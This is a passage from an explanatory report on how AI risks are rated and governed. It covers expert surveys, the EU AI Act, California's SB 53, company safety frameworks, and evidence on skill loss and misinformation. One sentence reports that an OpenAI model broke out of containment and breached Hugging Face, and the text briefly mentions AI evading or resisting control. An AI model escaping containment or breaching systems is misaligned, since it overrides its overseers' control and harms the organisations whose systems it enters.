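On scales from 1 to 5, the experts rated seven kinds of actor on their exposure to each risk and their responsibility for addressing it. AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people whom AI affects indirectly) had median exposure ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers typically scored 3 or 4, since they can be harmed by lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage. The companies that supply computing power and data mostly scored 2. Of 14 economic sectors, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

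Experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a responsibility score of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and gave "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) a 4 or 5 for most. Affected stakeholders usually scored 2 or 3.

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary for general readers, compares this division to aviation. Passengers are the most exposed to a crash, but nobody expects them to inspect the engines. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give manufacturers and regulators reasons to protect passengers. The summary describes the equivalents for AI as new or missing.

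A high rating for governance actors also does not show which of them should act. The four British departments that appeared to share responsibility for foreign disinformation are all governance actors, so a rating of 5 for the category would not indicate which department should lead.

Agreement was weakest in the middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most experts chose the median. For exposure, 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings met that standard, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Ratings of responsibility followed a similar pattern. The researchers think disagreements about exposure are mostly factual, so better evidence could settle them, while those about responsibility depend largely on value judgments, such as how far back along a supply chain liability should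 reach.

Experts disagreed about who is responsible for job losses. One argued that chatbot makers are no more responsible for call-centre workers than solar panel makers are for coal miners, and that the duty lies with the employers who adopt the technology. Another held cloud providers highly responsible because they favour large existing customers over small start-ups when computing power is scarce. On the loss of human agency, one expert placed the main responsibility on users, and another on the developers whose designs determine how much of it people hand over. More data on unemployment or chatbot use would not resolve either dispute.

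Some of the disagreement may come from experts using "responsible" in different senses. One expert rated governance actors "minimally responsible" for fraud, because holding them responsible is "like saying that judges are responsible for crimes being committed". But a regulator can have a duty to make banks and AI companies prevent fraud, even though it doesn't commit the fraud itself. This expert agreed that regulators should hold others to account, and so might want them to do exactly the same things as an expert who gave governance actors a 5.

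Saeri and colleagues see some value in sharing responsibility, since a safeguard at one company can catch what another misses. But they fear an accountability sink, especially because the two groups with the highest ratings, general-purpose developers and governance actors, could fail together. Competition penalises developers for taking precautions and gives them a reason to lobby governments for weaker rules. The panel gave competitive dynamics and governance failure a 14% to 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The researchers therefore want the main responsibility to stay with these two groups, with everyone else as an additional layer of defence.

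### How far to trust the numbers

Two risks with the same severity score could differ enormously in how much they matter, because the scale's levels are not equivalent across kinds of harm. Permanent authoritarian rule and a million deaths are both "catastrophic", but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

The panel may also be more worried than AI experts in general. Some members volunteered, and all of them rated the subjects they had chosen to work on. Someone who has spent years studying AI-enabled weapons probably thought they were dangerous to begin with. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did.

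Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures for catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. The panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range. But one tournament defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths, so a disaster that killed 5 million people would count only in the survey. The stricter definition must explain some of the difference, though nobody knows how much.

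Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. The platform question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Its threshold for deaths is a thousandth of the survey's and its financial threshold is twice the survey's, so this comparison isn't a close test either.

The published probabilities are averages, and the experts disagreed sharply about catastrophe. If 90 experts said 5% and ten said 75%, the average would be 12%, a figure none of them gave. The 10% line is also fairly arbitrary. The interval for false information, 8.9% to 18.1%, includes it, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the line.

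The ratings are also a year old. The panel finished in November 2025, and in July 2026, according to Axios, an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Experts might now rate cyberattacks as more likely to end in catastrophe. Their views on overreliance or the loss of consensus reality have probably changed less, because slow harms seldom produce a single event that prompts experts to reconsider.

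## Which harms laws, regulators and company safety rules cover

The surveyed experts mostly wanted governments and general-purpose AI developers to take the lead, but only laws and binding commitments can make them do so. Most of these rules apply either to decisions about individuals or to disasters above a high threshold. Two European Union laws could also cover slower damage to society as a whole, but neither requires anyone to reduce that damage to a set level.

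### A map of 1,000 governance documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to the repository's 24 subdomains. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies described in *Introducing AGORA* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024). People and software both help screen and annotate its entries.

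Reading so many documents by hand would take too long, so the team used a language model:

1. In a pilot, they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, as CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5.
2. The model scored every document on every subdomain. A score of 1 means no mention, 2 means a few sentences without specific measures, and 3 means clear measures, usually filling at least a paragraph.
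3. The team counted how many documents reached each score. The latest results use a snapshot of the archive from 23 March 2026, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative is still validating the method.

The subdomains with the fewest documents were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, the concentration of power and environmental harm.

Most of the documents are American and most are federal, so the map describes U.S. federal policy much better than EU or Chinese policy. It also includes many rules that never took effect. Of the documents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative classed as binding law, only 43% had passed, 46% were defunct, and the rest were still proposals.

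The model also tends to over-count, and sometimes marks a document as covering a risk because the text contains general language about governance. An earlier page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model interpreted "governance failure" too poorly for that risk's high ranking to be reliable. But over-counting can't explain why so few documents cover some harms, since the true numbers are, if anything, lower.

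### What federal documents leave out

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The table shows their count for each subdomain beside the share of the 74 taxonomies that mention it.

| Subdomain | Taxonomies that mention it | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents with detailed measures |
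|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 34% | 49% | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 37% | 41 |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 13% | 37 |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 13% | 25 |
| Loss of consensus reality | 16% | 6% | 12 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 5% | 7 |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 6% | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 3% | 1 |
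| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 1% | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 32% | 2% | 0 |

A given subdomain normally appears in a lower percentage of federal documents than of taxonomies, because a law usually has a narrower subject. The average federal document mentions just under four subdomains and the average taxonomy about eight, so we would expect the percentage for a typical subdomain to be roughly half as high among federal documents.

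The concentration of power and the devaluation of human effort fall much further, to a share in federal documents that is less than a tenth of their share in taxonomies. For false information and the loss of consensus reality, the figure is a little over a third, closer to what we would expect. Federal documents therefore underrepresent economic harms more than harms to public knowledge, at least relative to what researchers write about.

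Legislators neglect some catastrophic risks as well as middling harms. AI that pursues its own goals, a central worry of catastrophe researchers, appears in half the taxonomies but only 6% of federal documents. Attacks on AI systems, by contrast, appear in a larger share of federal documents than of taxonomies, probably because governments already had cybersecurity agencies and standards to build on. Hung and colleagues likewise find that risks with an established regulatory category get more attention, and that the neglected harms tend to be indirect, cumulative or without a clear person to hold responsible.

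These figures measure attention to AI and can't show whether a harm is unregulated. AGORA leaves out most general laws, but these can still apply to AI. For example, a gas turbine that powers a data centre needs an air pollution permit even if the statute doesn't mention AI. The problem is clearest in finance, which experts rated extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. Only 20% of the federal documents on fraud mention the sector, but banks are already regulated and fraud is a crime whether or not it involves AI.

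The study also counts a narrow bill and a major executive order equally.

### The main general laws and codes

The following rules cover AI, or large online services that use it, across many kinds of harm.

| Rule | Trigger | Threshold | Main duty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI for a listed purpose, such as hiring | No minimum number of victims | Manage risks, check data, keep records and allow human oversight | National authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems |
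| EU AI Act, systemic risk | A general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A company signs the safety chapter | Models with systemic risk | Assess four named risks and look for others | AI Office, through the AI Act |
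| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | A large online platform or search engine | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess systemic risks every year; Article 35 adds a duty to reduce them | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Report critical incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework | State attorney general |
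| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision about a person | No minimum number of victims | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | State attorney general |

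### Decisions about individuals

The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Most entries involve a decision about someone, such as whether to admit a student, grant a benefit or approve an asylum claim. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page explains that systems used to decide on benefits are included because they may affect a person's livelihood and fundamental rights.

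Two of the areas also cover harms to the public as a whole. AI that controls the safety of electricity or water supplies is high-risk, as is AI meant to influence how people vote. The list does not include share-trading programs, search summaries or chatbots used for everyday questions.

Software that filters job applications is on the list, so its vendors will have to manage its risks and meet accuracy standards. That should reduce wrongful rejections, but a vendor that sells the same model to five employers could comply without ever checking whether all five reject the same people.

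Employers and applicants will also have to wait for these protections. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for some high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2028.

Other changes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mainly protect identifiable victims. The regulation bans AI systems intended to create sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. It also lets more companies process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias.

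The same regulation weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the ability to use AI well. Companies now need only take measures to help staff develop it. Legislators thought the stricter duty was unsuitable for many companies and a burden on small ones. A company that tries to train its staff may now comply even if the staff still trust the software too much.

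Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, covered similar decisions, including those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. Legislators later postponed its start to June 2026. The law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of a protected trait such as race or age. An applicant whom a model rejects for using a two-column CV could not claim such discrimination unless the error fell more heavily on a protected group.

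### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, quote in full, has three main parts:

1. The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
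3. It can spread at scale through the companies and products that use the models.

The definition is broader than those in the American state laws. It doesn't require a single event or a minimum loss, so damage that builds up over ten years could qualify. The Act's introductory recitals also mention democratic processes, economic security and the spread of false content.

The first condition is harder for an everyday harm to meet. Only a very capable model can help design a weapon, but a model gets a pharmacy's opening hours wrong because it isn't capable enough. A lawyer could argue that people believe the error only because the model is usually reliable, and that the number of people it reaches is part of the danger. A regulator would have to accept that argument before the systemic-risk rules applied.

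The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

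A small team has to choose its cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such incidents are a reasonable priority, and they also give investigators a date and a company to start with.

### Four compulsory risks and thirteen systemic ones

Companies can use the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Every company that signs the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

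Uuk and colleagues list 13 categories of systemic risk, compared with the Code's four. They started with 1,781 documents and had 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers screened these and kept 86, from which the team drew the categories. The next table matches the two lists.

| Category in Uuk and colleagues | Closest compulsory risk in the Code | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Warfare | Weapons | Close |
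| Control | Loss of control | Close |
| Security | Cyberattacks | Partial; omits arms races and geopolitical instability |
| Information | Harmful manipulation | Partial; omits honest errors |
| Democracy | Harmful manipulation | Partial; omits other causes of declining trust in institutions |
| Economy | None | None |
| Power | None | None |
| Environment | None | None |
| Discrimination | None | None |
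| Fundamental rights | None | None |
| Governance | None | None |
| Irreversible change to society | None | None |
| Harms to non-humans | None | None |

Eight of the 13 categories have no compulsory counterpart. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code lists several possibilities, including environmental damage, threats to economic security and concentration of power. But each company initially decides which of these risks its own model poses. A developer that expects its model to replace many workers could decide that unemployment depends on employers and leave it out.

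The Act covers some of the missing categories elsewhere. Its high-risk rules address discrimination, and developers of general-purpose models must document the models' energy use. "Governance" is mostly a hazard, and it would make little sense to require a company to test its model for weaknesses in the company's regulator. The economy, the concentration of power and irreversible social change are more serious omissions because the Act sets no other detailed duties for them. Competition and employment laws may help with the first two.

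A harm's presence among the 13 isn't proof that companies should have to assess it. Uuk and colleagues based this first version of their taxonomy on a rapid review, and recorded what researchers had written without judging how plausible it was. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Still, Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks tend to be cumulative rather than sudden. Three of the Code's four compulsory risks, by contrast, are mainly about sudden disasters.

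### Search engines and the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act comes closer to covering small, widespread losses. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess four groups of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including consumer protection;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

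These risks can come from the ordinary design of a service, so the article applies even without an attacker, a powerful model or a single disaster. Google Search has been subject to it since 2023, so Google must consider whether features such as AI Overviews create any of these risks in Europe and take reasonable measures against those it finds. If it doesn't, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

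Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a wrong answer about a medicine could count as a public health risk, and one about a refund as a consumer protection risk. EU readers therefore have a regulator with power over lawful mistakes in search summaries, which British readers lack. But Google makes the initial assessment, and an independent auditor checks its compliance every year. The Act also sets no accuracy target. If Google concluded that a 4% error rate was harmless overall, the Commission would need evidence of damage across society to challenge it, and nobody has yet measured that damage.

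A chatbot that is not part of a search engine or platform may have none of these duties, because the Commission can designate it only if it fits one of the Act's categories and has at least 45 million monthly users.

### A $2 billion loss without an incident

Suppose a popular chatbot gives 20 million Americans wrong answers about fees, refunds and deadlines over a year, and each person loses $100 as a result. The losses total $2 billion, which is "severe" on the five-level scale and twice the financial threshold in California's SB 53.

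SB 53 nevertheless has other conditions for a catastrophic risk.

| Condition | Does the loss meet it? |
|---|---|
| More than $1 billion in damage | Yes |
| Damage to property, or its loss | Probably, if the lost money counts |
| A single incident | Probably not, since the errors happened separately over a year |
| The model helped create a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control | No |

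The type of conduct matters too, not just the number of incidents. If one faulty update caused all 20 million errors in an afternoon, they might count as a single incident, but an honest mistake about a refund is still not theft or a cyberattack. The loss might qualify if the chatbot had instead deceived 20 million people into sending it $100 each, with no human supervising it.

Legislators had reasons to limit SB 53 this way. The law is about catastrophes from the most advanced models, and it is easier for a company to test whether a model helps someone make a weapon than to predict a year's worth of small errors. Without the single-incident condition, almost any widely used product could eventually cross the $1 billion damage threshold, including Google Maps if it sent enough drivers the wrong way.

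A user could sue individually, but it would hardly be worthwhile. Filing a small claim in California costs $30 for a loss of this size. If the user has a 25% chance of winning $100 and recovering the fee, and a 75% chance of losing the $30, the expected gain is $2.50. The user would also have to save the answer, show that it caused the loss and spend a morning in court.

A class action could combine the claims, and class actions exist for this kind of loss. But the users asked different questions and relied on the answers in different ways, so a court might decide that their cases have too little in common. The chatbot's terms may also warn of mistakes or require users to settle disputes individually.

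US consumer law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against unfair business practices. Under its 1980 policy on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. That principle fits the $2 billion loss much better than SB 53 does, but a map of AI-specific documents would normally omit the policy. The FTC would still have to show that users could not reasonably have avoided the loss and that the chatbot's benefits did not outweigh it. The company could reply that users could have checked an official website, and that correct answers saved them more than $2 billion.

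### Company safety frameworks

Leading developers also have their own rules on when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The table compares three of them.

| Framework | Main risks it tracks | Persuasion and manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that automates AI research | Outside the framework's main risks; rules for users restrict it |
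| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Moved out of the framework in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; AI that resists control | Added to the framework in 2025 |

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks and graded each model on it from low to critical. A model still rated high after safeguards could not be released. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's written persuasion just inside medium.

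Under the 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It now addresses persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

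Rules still cover persuasion, but OpenAI no longer promises to withhold a model that exceeds a measured level of persuasive ability. One argument for the change is that persuasion is hard to measure in a laboratory, and a team that investigates real propaganda campaigns may learn more than one that tests volunteers. But such a team usually finds a campaign after it has started, and because it looks for people who misuse the product, it would be less likely to notice a model that slowly made millions of ordinary users more deferential.

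Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite decision and extended its framework to models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. OpenAI still has to assess the risk of harmful manipulation for its most advanced models in Europe, because it has signed the EU's Code, which makes that assessment compulsory.

None of the three frameworks would cover the $2 billion loss. It is far below OpenAI's threshold, it happens gradually, and the company could correct the errors and refund users. These are sensible reasons to leave it out of an emergency plan. The omission would become a problem only if governments treated such a plan as a full account of the harm a company might do.

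### Scores for 21 governance instruments

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 prominent instruments, including laws and company frameworks, on their coverage of 29 risks. A score of 0 means no mention, 1 means a mention, 2 means specific provisions, and 3 means provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64.

| Risk area | Average of 21 instruments | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
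|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The companies' own frameworks scored higher than the EU AI Act on alignment and control, where the Act scored 1.3, and on security and conflict, where it scored 0.5. Franklin argues that companies write detailed rules for technical dangers because safe products let them keep growing, and say little about job losses or market concentration because the companies contribute to both. Franklin also gives a simpler explanation, that developers already know how to test a model for dangerous behaviour but have no comparable tool for unemployment.

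The scores are one person's judgements, although Franklin publishes the reasoning behind them. They are also inconsistent, because Franklin writes that no corporate framework scored 3 on any risk, but an average of 2.3 is impossible without at least one 3. California's SB 53 now lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so a company's promises about catastrophic risks are less voluntary than before.

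The low overall average doesn't necessarily mean that the risks lack enforceable rules. If each of the 29 risks had one law that scored 3 and the other 20 instruments didn't cover it, every risk would have enforceable rules, but the average would be 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14, which is much lower than the real figure.

A risk that none of the instruments covers is a better sign of a gap. Franklin found 11 risks with almost no coverage anywhere, including the loss of human skills and threats to the stability of the whole economy. General laws could still cover some of these, since central banks already watch for financial crises whatever the cause. It is harder to think of an existing regulator whose job is to monitor the loss of human skills.

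## Harms to shared knowledge, human skill and public institutions

AI could erode human skills, shrink the set of facts that most people accept, and weaken institutions that have relied on the effort of applying to deter weak applications. These harms would all build up slowly, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### A shared factual record

People settle many arguments by pointing to a source that both sides accept, such as a newspaper or an official statistic. AI could weaken that habit even if nobody tries to deceive anyone:

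1. AI makes plausible text and images cheap, so more of what people find online is synthetic, and some of it is wrong.
2. Websites and other AI systems copy the errors. A reader who checks three sites may find the same mistake three times and take it for confirmation.
3. Chatbots answer each person privately. A newspaper's error is public, so one correction can reach many readers, but usually nobody else sees a chatbot's answer.
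4. People who get their answers from AI visit publishers less often, which leaves less money for the reporters who check facts.

Deliberate disinformation can make all of this worse, but governments have people working on it. France set up the agency Viginum in 2021 to detect foreign digital interference, and Sweden has had a Psychological Defence Agency since 2022. Britain has a government team that monitors false narratives, although departments have disputed who leads on the issue. These bodies look for hostile campaigns, so their work doesn't cover unintended errors, such as a chatbot giving someone the wrong tax deadline.

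AI assistants often make mistakes when they answer questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Newer models may do better. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because the assistants compete with them for an audience.

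There is much less evidence that these errors have changed what the public believes. In 2025 only 7% of people in the Reuters Institute's international survey used chatbots for news each week, though the figure has probably risen since. *Misinformation Reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown, partly because people could already find far more false content than they wanted to read, so a larger supply would make little difference unless demand also grew.

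Personalised content also seems less powerful than many people feared. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one percentage point to the shift in their views. More worryingly, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

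AI can also weaken false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

These experiments tested short conversations, so they could not detect the effects of millions of people consulting private sources for years. Researchers studying those effects will struggle to find a comparison group that has lived without AI.

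Taxonomies name this harm, although only 16% include the loss of consensus reality. Communication researchers study misinformation closely, but none of the three AI research communities treats its slow, accidental form as a main concern. The European Commission could act against the largest platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, and competition authorities could protect publishers' income, but neither has a duty to maintain a shared record. No one is therefore responsible for addressing the harm, but nobody has shown that it is large. The experts who rank it among their top concerns may turn out to be right, but current evidence falls well short of supporting that ranking.

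### Skill and judgment

People need practice to learn and keep most skills. If AI does the work, a beginner may never learn the skill and an expert may slowly lose it. Either will then find it harder to notice the AI's mistakes. For one person this can be a sensible trade-off, as it was with calculators. It becomes a wider problem when a hospital or a software company no longer has enough people who can check the AI's work or take over when it fails.

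Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the first part of this mechanism in three experiments with 1,222 people. In one, Americans worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half of the participants had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, while the control group solved 74%. The assistant group also skipped almost twice as many problems as the control group.

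The comparison was not quite fair. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because a weak solver could pass by copying the assistant's answers. The group without AI therefore probably lost more of its weakest solvers.

To correct this, the researchers repeated the experiment and decided whom to exclude using a short test given before anyone had access to AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

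How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had it. In the repeat experiment, 61% of users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those most inclined to give up may have been the ones who asked for answers. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little reason to persist.

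Two other trials had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes one by Shen and Tamkin, who had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming task.

Researchers have used colonoscopy to test whether working professionals lose a skill they already have when they use AI. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, who compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres introduced it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using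 AI.

| Study | People | While using AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, repeat experiment | 585 US adults | Solved more problems than the control group | Solved 71%, against 77% in the control group |
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 students | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | No significant saving in time | Test scores 17% lower |
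| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | Not compared | Found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced doctors | Found larger polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies, up from 31.9% | 36.3% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced doctors | 26.7%, against 28.3% before | 27.2% |

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding a growth fell by 31% after adjustment for other factors, with a 95% interval from 11% to 47%. For the experienced Norwegians, the odds fell by 7%, and the interval was from a fall of 24% to a rise of 12%. A true fall of 15% would fit both intervals, although the two teams counted different kinds of growth.

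Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never came to depend on AI, because it had not helped them find more polyps. The Polish study covered only three months on either side of the change and had no control group, so a different mix of patients could account for some of the fall. The Norwegian figures for less experienced doctors are also uncertain, since three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after they stopped using AI.

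Sánchez also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than in a real clinic, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead doctors but doesn't measure how often they do in practice.

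Some loss of skill may be worth accepting. In a colonoscopy trial in Sánchez's review, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14.4 points. Suppose that using AI also lowered those doctors' detection rate by 6 points when they worked without it, as in Poland. The hospital would still find growths in more patients overall if it used AI in at least 30% of procedures. But if AI gave no benefit, as with the experienced Norwegians, nothing would offset a loss of skill.

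#### What the research on students supports

Education has the largest body of research. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed it in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published by Stanford University's AI Hub for Education. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence. Many of the others never set out to measure cause and effect, so missing that standard doesn't make them bad papers.

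Walker and colleagues found that AI helped students more often when they used it to understand new material than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. One study they describe comes close to measuring the harm across a large population. After ChatGPT's release, students on a mathematics platform spent less time on text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on graph problems, which are not. In supervised tests, their results on text problems also got worse relative to their results on graph problems.

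AI can also build skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation, a large effect. In Bastani's trial, a version of the tutor that gave structured help largely avoided the damage to exam scores, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). The same paper cautions that the existing trials don't establish a lasting loss of skill. Some of the American studies in the Stanford review retested students, but only three days to a week later.

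People may not choose the more demanding kind of help if the easy kind is free. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for more AI help when each request was cheaper, and those who asked for help did worse once it was unavailable.

A school that relies on a simple summary of this research could easily be misled. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that pooled earlier research on AI in education. All 39 reported positive findings, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

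#### Who looks after skills

School authorities have begun to restrict student AI use on their own. In September 2026, New York City banned AI for students through eighth grade (roughly age 14) for the coming school year (ABC News, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*, 2026). The ban affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's total (Klein, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, 2026). Los Angeles announced a moratorium the same week.

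Both districts had blocked ChatGPT once before, in the winter of 2022–23, and were reconsidering within months (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). A ban prevents students from copying AI answers at school, but it also rules out AI tutoring, which sometimes helps, and does little about homework done at home.

Still, school districts can be responsible for addressing pupils' loss of skill, because they have the duty to teach, the power to set rules and at least some of the means to act. Responsibility for doctors' skills is partly assigned. Hospitals could measure how well their staff perform without AI, and Britain's General Medical Council has received referrals about doctors who misused AI, according to an opinion article that Sánchez cites.

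Taxonomies name overreliance on AI fairly often, and researchers in education and human-computer interaction study it as a main subject. But for most working adults, no one is responsible for preventing the loss of skill it can cause. An employer benefits at once when a junior programmer finishes faster with AI. If that programmer can't find a fault in the code ten years later, the problem may fall to a different employer.

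### Emotional dependence on chatbots

People can depend on AI for company as well as for answers. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot for longer each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use rather than resulted from it.

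This harm was among the first of the slow-moving harms to be made a specific institution's responsibility. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companies that offer AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they aren't talking to a person. The state's attorney general enforces it. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, adds protections for children and lets injured users sue. Legislators had identifiable victims to consider because the families of several teenagers who died had sued chatbot companies.

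The laws cover part of the problem, but neither protects users when a company withdraws a companion they depend on. Such a withdrawal caused the grief that Rowe and colleagues found on Reddit.

### Institutions that use effort as a filter

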